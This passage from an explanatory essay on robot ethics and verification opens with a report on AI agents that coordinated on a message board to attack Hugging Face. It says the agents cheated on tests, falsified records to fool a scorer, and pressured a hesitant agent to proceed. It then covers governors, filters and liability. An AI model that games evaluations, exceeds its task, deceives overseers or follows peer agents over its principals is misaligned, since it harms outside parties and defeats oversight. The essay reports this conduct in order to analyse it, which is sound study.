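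The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The earliest messages were mostly questions and requests for help. Later the agents mainly shared findings and ideas, mostly about how to cheat on the test.

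The agents that began to cheat had usually received tasks that an unintended fault in the test made impossible. They still tried to get a passing score. They soon had the right answers, but concluded that an automated scorer would reject any obtained by cheating. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, and less an attempt to steal answers. The scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the effort could not have improved the agents' scores.

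OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) focuses more on agents searching for solutions, but it also describes agents that carried on for days after finding the right answer. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved.

Fear of failing a task does not explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little left to lose. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. METR concluded that they joined because they expected the research to be broadly useful and were generally inclined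 to help their "peers".

OpenAI lists four causes of the incident: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. In one case, an agent stopped after writing that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

These agents loosely resemble the evolved robots. Most of the activity came from copies of one model, and identical robots evolved to help one another most readily. The resemblance is limited because nobody bred the agents for their success as a group. OpenAI suspects instead that models trained to work in teams on some tasks carried the habit over to tasks they were meant to do alone. It also found that unauthorised communication became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

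The question of deception is easier to answer here than it was for robots with 30 connections. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified small parts of those records to test a way of misleading the scorer, and some wrote that this was their purpose. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote about fooling an automated scorer, never people, but people who relied on the same records would also have been misled.

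The investigation had several limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start of the period, but nearly all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied for much of the reading on AI tools that it calls often unreliable, and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

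The agents were also poorly coordinated. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, yet the group still went on to cause harm. That makes the incident harder to dismiss as the work of one unusually determined agent.

### When interaction leads to cooperation

Cooperation among machines is good for people only if the machines' shared goal includes the people it affects. The agents in July cooperated fairly well, and Hugging Face was harmed as a result. A care home that scored its robots as a team would have to deduct points for blocked wheelchairs as well as award them for deliveries. Assigning each robot to one person would not solve this. Clarke quotes one of Asimov's robots telling a human that it must put her safety ahead of someone else's. If every resident had such a robot, the robots could all jam the same doorway in a fire.

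Scoring a whole group hides what each robot did. In the 2007 experiment, unrelated robots under group selection used their lights honestly, but they were the worst of the four types at finding food when the lights were off. Robots that performed poorly in good groups became parents along with the rest. Designers can reduce this problem by scoring each robot's deliveries separately and penalizing every robot involved in a shared harm. If only the second robot to park were penalized for blocking the corridor, the first would gain nothing by moving.

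The choice of tasks also affects whether agents cooperate or cheat. Strangers worked together to push large tokens until small ones let them earn points more easily. The agents in the hacking test earned nothing for admitting that a task was impossible, so they could score on such a task only by cheating. Some credit for honestly reporting failure would have given them another option. It would also tempt agents to give up on tasks they could have solved, so someone would have to check a sample of the reports.

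Sharing information can prevent harm or make it worse. One message about the poison would have saved the victim in *The Naked Sun*, and one about a parked robot would have kept the corridor clear. In July, open-ended messages let the agents combine their discoveries and persuade one another to attack. OpenAI does not regard communication itself as a problem and still deploys agents that work in teams. For robots in a care home, a fixed list of safety messages, such as "parked on the left, ten metres from the lift", would provide most of the benefit. But the agents built their message board from a system meant for something else, so the list is useful only if people also watch for messages that aren't on it.

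A robot must also be able to refuse another robot. The agent that stopped before attacking had made the right decision, but reversed it when a second agent told it to go ahead. Asimov's Second Law would have given the second agent's deadline no authority, because it requires obedience only to human beings. But robots often pass on instructions from people, so a robot that receives such an instruction would need some way to check that a person really gave it.

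## Can anyone guarantee that such a robot keeps its rules, and who answers if it does not?

Nobody can guarantee that a robot will never hurt anyone, but engineers can guarantee some narrower things. Testing can give a probable upper limit on how often a robot will cause harm, as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Mathematical proof can show that a program always ranks its options as its rules require, but not that its information about the world is correct. A filter can block some actions even when they come from an evolved controller that nobody understands. If the robot still hurts someone, the people who chose how to build it, what to score it on and where to use it are usually responsible, although some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm learning machines do.

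### What a clean test record proves

A robot that has never hurt anyone in testing may be safe, or it may have been lucky. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how dangerous a lucky robot could be. Suppose each delivery has the same small chance *p* of hurting someone, independently of the others. The chance that *n* deliveries in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

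(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 clean deliveries, the designers can say with 95% confidence that the robot hurts someone in at most about one delivery in 100. If the true rate were higher, 300 clean deliveries in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they need about 3 million clean deliveries. At 30 deliveries a day, that would take one robot about 274 years, or a fleet of 1,000 robots 100 days. If one accident happens during the test, they need about 4.7 million deliveries.

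The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Three million deliveries in homes without small children provide no evidence about how the robot behaves around crawling toddlers. The calculation also assumes that the designers chose the robot before they tested it. Suppose evolutionary search produces 100 controllers that each hurt someone in one delivery in 1,000. After 3,000 test deliveries each, about five will have clean records by luck. If the designers keep those five and apply the rule of three to the same records, they will overestimate the controllers' safety. Selection can miss rare harms in this way too, and the remedy is to test the chosen controller again without counting its earlier record.

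If a robot changes after the test, its old record may not apply. If the fleet of 1,000 gets a new controller every week, each version makes only 210,000 deliveries, enough to show a rate below about one in 70,000. The designers can carry over earlier evidence only if they have another reason to think the change did not affect safety. When robots reproduce, every newborn may have a new controller. Eiben and colleagues therefore argue that people must judge the risk of the generations an evolving population might produce, as well as of the robots that exist today.

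### Checking an ethical governor

A proof covers every case, so it avoids the need for millions of trials. The usual method is model checking, in which one program checks that a stated property holds on every path another program could take. This is hard to do for a whole robot, so researchers have concentrated on the part that applies the rules. The roboticist Ronald Arkin called such a part an "ethical governor". Like Vanderelst and Winfield's Ethical Layer, it can overrule the rest of the robot's planned actions.

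Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine as a governor that they could check in this way, described in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. The governor uses the predicted results to select the actions least harmful to humans, then keeps those least harmful to the robot.

To check the governor by itself, the researchers gave it four abstract actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes, or none: a human falls into a hole, the robot falls into a hole, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. The model checker explored all of them and proved that the governor selects an action that lets a human fall only if every other action would too.

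The researchers also tested the governor in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, where two humans moved towards the hole at random. They proved that if the robot knew a human was in danger and had a clear path to that human, the human never fell in. But they could not prove that humans never fell in, because one of the humans did about 72% of the time. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which left the hole between it and the second human. Nobody was in danger when it made that move, so the governor allowed it. The governor evaluated one action at a time and could not predict that a harmless move would make a later rescue impossible.

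### Proving a ranking based on Asimov's laws

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues checked a governor that ranks tasks by all three of Asimov's laws. It ran on a NAO robot in an arena like the one Vanderelst and Winfield used. To choose between two tasks, the governor compares how far each would leave the person from danger. If both distances are safe enough, it compares how well the tasks carry out any order. If they tie on that, it compares the danger to the robot.

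The model checker proved one property for each law:

- **First Law:** The chosen task never puts the person in significantly more danger than the alternative.
- **Second Law:** If the alternative would have carried out an order better, it would also have put the person in more danger.
- **Third Law:** If the alternative would have kept the robot safer, it would also have been worse for the person or for the order.

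The work grew very quickly with the number of tasks:

| Tasks compared | States explored | Time to prove each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, with extra assumptions | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The researchers ran the three-task check without the extra assumptions and stopped it after a week. The main one was that comparisons are consistent, so that if task A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is safer than C. This is reasonable for distances, but a governor that received inconsistent comparisons might not choose any task. Bremner and colleagues suggest running a monitor on the robot to detect when an assumption has failed and the proof no longer applies.

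They consider three tasks enough because the governor generates three rescue points when it expects someone to get hurt. But in the rescue experiments, the robot compared five options, because it also considered its two original destinations. Given the proof for three, the ranking probably also works for five, but the model checker did not test that.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only how the governor chooses based on the information it receives. In the NAO experiments, four overhead cameras tracked markers on both robots. If a camera had missed the person, the governor could have ranked its tasks correctly and still let her walk into danger.

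Predictions can also be wrong. The robot misjudged how long it and the person would take to walk, and in one rescue it reached her from the side instead of standing in her path as planned. It had kept correcting its plan on the way and got close enough to stop her, but the proof did not guarantee that it would.

The model checker also examined a model that software had extracted from the robot's Python code, rather than the running code. A mistake in the extraction could make a faulty governor look correct.

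The rules may be wrong even if the robot applies them perfectly. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher describe a simulated smart home that ruled out evacuating its residents during a fire at night, when it should have evacuated them. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology which, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and switched-on lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The residents needed the lights to see their way out, so evacuating them would have used a bad effect to save their lives.

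Each entry looked sensible, so the people affected could easily have approved the whole specification. Dennis and Fisher recommend proving two separate things: that the program applies its rules correctly, and that the rules give the right answer in situations where people agree what that is. Checking that the house always evacuates during a fire would have exposed the mistake. Such a check would not help with conflicts on which people disagree, such as which of two equally endangered people to save.

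### Why no checker works for every program

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that nobody can write a program that determines, for any robot controller, whether it will ever break a rule. Such a program would remove the need to prove each robot safe separately.

In one thought experiment, an engineer delivers new software for a railway switch. She may have hidden an instruction in it that will one day send a trolley into a group of workers. A robot guard must detain her if the software can ever do this and release her if it cannot. The guard has the complete code and unlimited time, and one of its two choices is clearly right. Even so, no guard that runs on a computer can choose correctly for every possible program.

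The argument relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. The problem is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case, for the following reason:

1. Suppose a program called Halt could always do it.
2. Write another program, Contrary, that reads the code of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop if it read its own code. If Halt answers yes, Contrary runs forever. If Halt answers no, Contrary stops.
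3. Now let Contrary read its own code. If Halt predicts that it will stop, it runs forever, and if Halt predicts that it will run forever, it stops.
4. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues use this to prove a result about harm. For any program *B*, one can write railway software that responds to a signal *n* symbols long by running the first *n* steps of *B*. If *B* stops within those steps, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it leaves the switch alone. Some signal will therefore endanger the workers if and only if *B* eventually stops. A guard that could always determine whether such software is safe could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Banning slow or endless programs would not help, because the railway software always responds quickly.

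*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies similar reasoning to what it calls the harming problem, deciding whether running a program will harm humans.

The limit depends on the kind of rule. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, points out that if a program breaks a ban, someone who watches for long enough will see it happen, but years of good behaviour do not prove that it never will. One of his example programs looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that none exists, so nobody can currently certify that the safe will stay shut.

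Duties to act are even harder to verify. Suppose a robot must eventually answer every call for help. An observer can never confirm that the robot has broken this rule, because it might still answer, or that it will always keep the rule, because it might ignore the next call. Pérez-Acle connects this problem with the First Law's inaction clause. In practice, designers would add a deadline, such as 30 seconds, which would let an observer confirm a failure.

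### Why some robots can still be verified

The undecidability result rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not prevent anyone from verifying a particular robot. A care home needs an answer only for the robots it wants to use, and it can reject any that nobody has proved safe. This policy would exclude some safe robots, which may be a commercial loss but does not endanger residents.

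Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that manufacturers supply a specification, the software and a proof that the software meets the specification, in a form that a computer can check. A computer can check a finished proof even though no computer can find one for every safe program. A designer who uses evolutionary search could discard every controller that comes without such a proof.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building AI systems from parts that engineers have already verified. It also points out that a typical neural network always finishes its calculation, because data passes through a fixed number of layers. If the number of possible inputs is also fixed, a computer could in principle check the network's response to each one. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) makes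 the same point about any program with limited running time and a limited number of possible states.

A check that is possible in principle can still require an impossible amount of work. A simple evolved controller that reads eight 10-bit sensors has 2⁸⁰ possible inputs, and checking a billion per second would take about 38 million years. Researchers can save work by dividing the inputs into regions where the controller's network follows a simple formula and checking each region as a whole. Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for all programs, because any checker that is always correct must run some of them for almost the entire time limit. But he also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the undecidability problem comes mainly from programs built to defeat the checker, and an evolved controller for driving down a hallway is unlikely to resemble those programs.

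A larger difficulty is that robots act repeatedly. Each movement changes what the sensors detect next, so proving that each response is acceptable does not prove that the whole sequence is. Melo and colleagues warn that a system can become impossible to check when it runs in an unlimited loop, even if it always finishes each calculation. They suggest forcing it to reach a final state after a set number of steps. A delivery robot could do this by returning to its dock after each trip, but it would be hard for a robot that must keep watch all night.

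### Filters that block forbidden actions

Another approach is to leave the controller unverified and check each action just before the robot carries it out. Melo and colleagues describe a simple version of this run-time filter, in which a separate program, the judge, approves or rejects each action the controller proposes. If the judge rejects an action, the robot performs a default action that the judge is known to approve.

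For example, the tea robot's judge could reject any movement above walking pace when something warm is within a metre, and the default could be to brake. The robot would then never carry out a forbidden command, however strange its controller. This guarantee holds only if the controller always finishes its calculation or the robot brakes after a time limit.

The filter blocks a harmful movement only if the judge classifies it as harmful. If the heat sensor misses a child in a thick coat, the judge will approve the movement that hits her. The filter also needs an acceptable default in every situation. Braking is usually safe, but not if the robot blocks a fire exit. Under the whole First Law there may be no acceptable default, for example when a shelf is falling on two people and the robot can reach only one.

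Bremner and colleagues point out another weakness in a filter that only rejects actions. It cannot make a robot help anyone if the controller never proposes a rescue. Their governor therefore includes a planner that proposes places where the robot could intercept someone heading for danger. This makes the governor more useful but harder to verify, since the planner's rules of thumb suited one simple arena.

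A filter may also allow a series of small risks that add up to a large one. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes keeping a running total, called "mechanical guilt", of how far a system's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. A supervisor could then intervene when many slightly careless movements accumulate, even if each would have passed the filter by itself.

For a robot that keeps evolving, the filter, like any other safeguard, has to be somewhere that mutation cannot reach.

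### Safeguards for robots that reproduce

Eiben and colleagues propose three ways to keep control of physical robots that reproduce and evolve.

Centralised reproduction addresses the risk of uncontrolled multiplication by letting robots reproduce only at a facility that people control. Staff can count the robots, limit how many the facility makes each day, test the new ones and stop evolution by shutting the facility down. Eiben and colleagues consider it very unlikely that robots would find another way to reproduce. People could make this harder still by controlling the supply of a part that every robot needs, such as a processor.

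The second safeguard is to simulate future generations and intervene if dangerous traits appear. Eiben and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet accurately predict how robots would evolve in the real world, but they note that weather forecasts are useful without being exact. Robots can also record far more about themselves than animals can. A population could evolve to stop sharing these records, so every robot would need a built-in recorder like those in aircraft.

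The third is to give robots values that make them less dangerous, such as having no wish to reproduce outside the facility. Since evolution could change these values, staff would have to check that each newborn robot had inherited them. They could even check the genetic code before building the robot and destroy any code that failed.

How well screening works depends on where the robot's values are stored. If a rule is in a separate block of code, a computer can quickly detect any change by comparing the newborn's copy with the original, bit by bit. If it exists only as a pattern in an evolved neural network, staff have to test behaviour, and the rule of three applies to each newborn. A test of 300 encounters without harm would show only that the robot probably causes harm in fewer than one encounter in 100. Repeated screening could also favour robots that behave well only during the test,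 as Ofria's digital organisms did. These limits are a strong reason to put the most important rules in a fixed filter and let evolution shape everything else.

Human feelings could weaken all three safeguards. Eiben and colleagues suggest that robots might evolve big eyes or appealing sounds because people would give the robots they like more energy or let them reproduce. Staff might then hesitate to shut the facility down. Some people may also come to see evolving robots as a form of life and question whether stopping their evolution is right.

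### The responsibility gap

A robot may still hurt someone despite these precautions. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to blame. Engineers are usually held responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns or evolves moves away from its original program, and nobody can test everything it might do. Matthias thinks it would be unfair to hold its makers responsible for a harmful action they neither programmed nor could have foreseen. He called this lack of a responsible person the responsibility gap and proposed insurance through which everyone involved would share the cost of such accidents.

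Marino and Tamburini reply that people can be responsible for things they do not fully control. Parents, for example, may have to pay for damage their child causes if they failed to supervise the child properly. Peter Asaro points out that civil law already treats dangerous products this way. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn customers of a danger it knew about, or for overlooking one it should have foreseen.

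These replies are persuasive in most cases, because designers can often foresee a kind of accident even when they cannot foresee a particular one. Suppose a company evolves a delivery robot using a score that does not penalize pushing people, then lets it keep evolving in a care home. The company could not have predicted that the robot would push a particular resident on a particular day, but it chose the score, and researchers have published many cases of evolution exploiting such omissions. Similarly, a manufacturer that has shown only that its robot's accident rate is below one in a million deliveries should expect up to ten accidents in 10 million deliveries. Murphy and Woods's replacement laws also place the duty on the people who deploy the robot.

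Matthias has a stronger case when the robot has changed through many generations. Eiben and colleagues find it unclear how far the original designers are responsible for effects several generations later. They draw on a theory of meaningful human control, which requires that the system behave in line with human interests and that at least one person understand both how it works and why its behaviour matters morally. They think their safeguards go a long way towards meeting the first requirement, but acknowledge that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second. One reasonable response is that a company should not release robots that reproduce until somebody has that understanding. If it releases them anyway, it is responsible for that decision, even if nobody could have predicted what followed.

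Englert and colleagues worry that organisations will use undecidability as an excuse. A government whose weapon killed civilians might call it an "unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". This would misuse the theorem, because no theorem requires anyone to deploy a weapon that they were unable to verify. To prevent such evasions, they recommend that every autonomous robot have a registered legal custodian, as a car has a registered keeper, who answers for it if it does harm. (They would prefer that nobody develop autonomous weapons at all.)

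Finding out who was at fault also requires evidence. Bremner and colleagues' governor keeps a timestamped log of the options it evaluated, their scores and the rule used to choose between them. Investigators could use such a log to tell whether the robot failed to see a person or saw her and ranked her safety too low. Englert and colleagues would add digital signatures so that nobody could secretly alter the log. For evolving robots, Eiben and colleagues suggest keeping each robot's genetic code and family tree, which could show when a dangerous change first appeared. Investigating harm that no single robot caused would require logs from all the robots involved.

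### Product liability and AI law

European law leaves a much smaller gap than Matthias feared, at least for compensation. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if they were not careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer usually has a defence if the defect did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software or updates that it still controls.

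The directive also helps injured people who could not explain how an evolved controller works. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for them to prove a defect, but a defect is likely, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can then try to disprove this.

One defence resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless the country has removed this defence. The test is based on scientific knowledge as a whole, not the company's knowledge, so a company could not rely on its own ignorance of specification gaming.

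The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm by requiring risk management, automatic logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, although these duties have not yet taken effect. Such a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes that its provider planned and had assessed in advance. This exception could suit a robot that adjusts its speed within fixed limits. It would be much harder to use for open-ended evolution, because the provider would have to describe the changes before evolution produced them.
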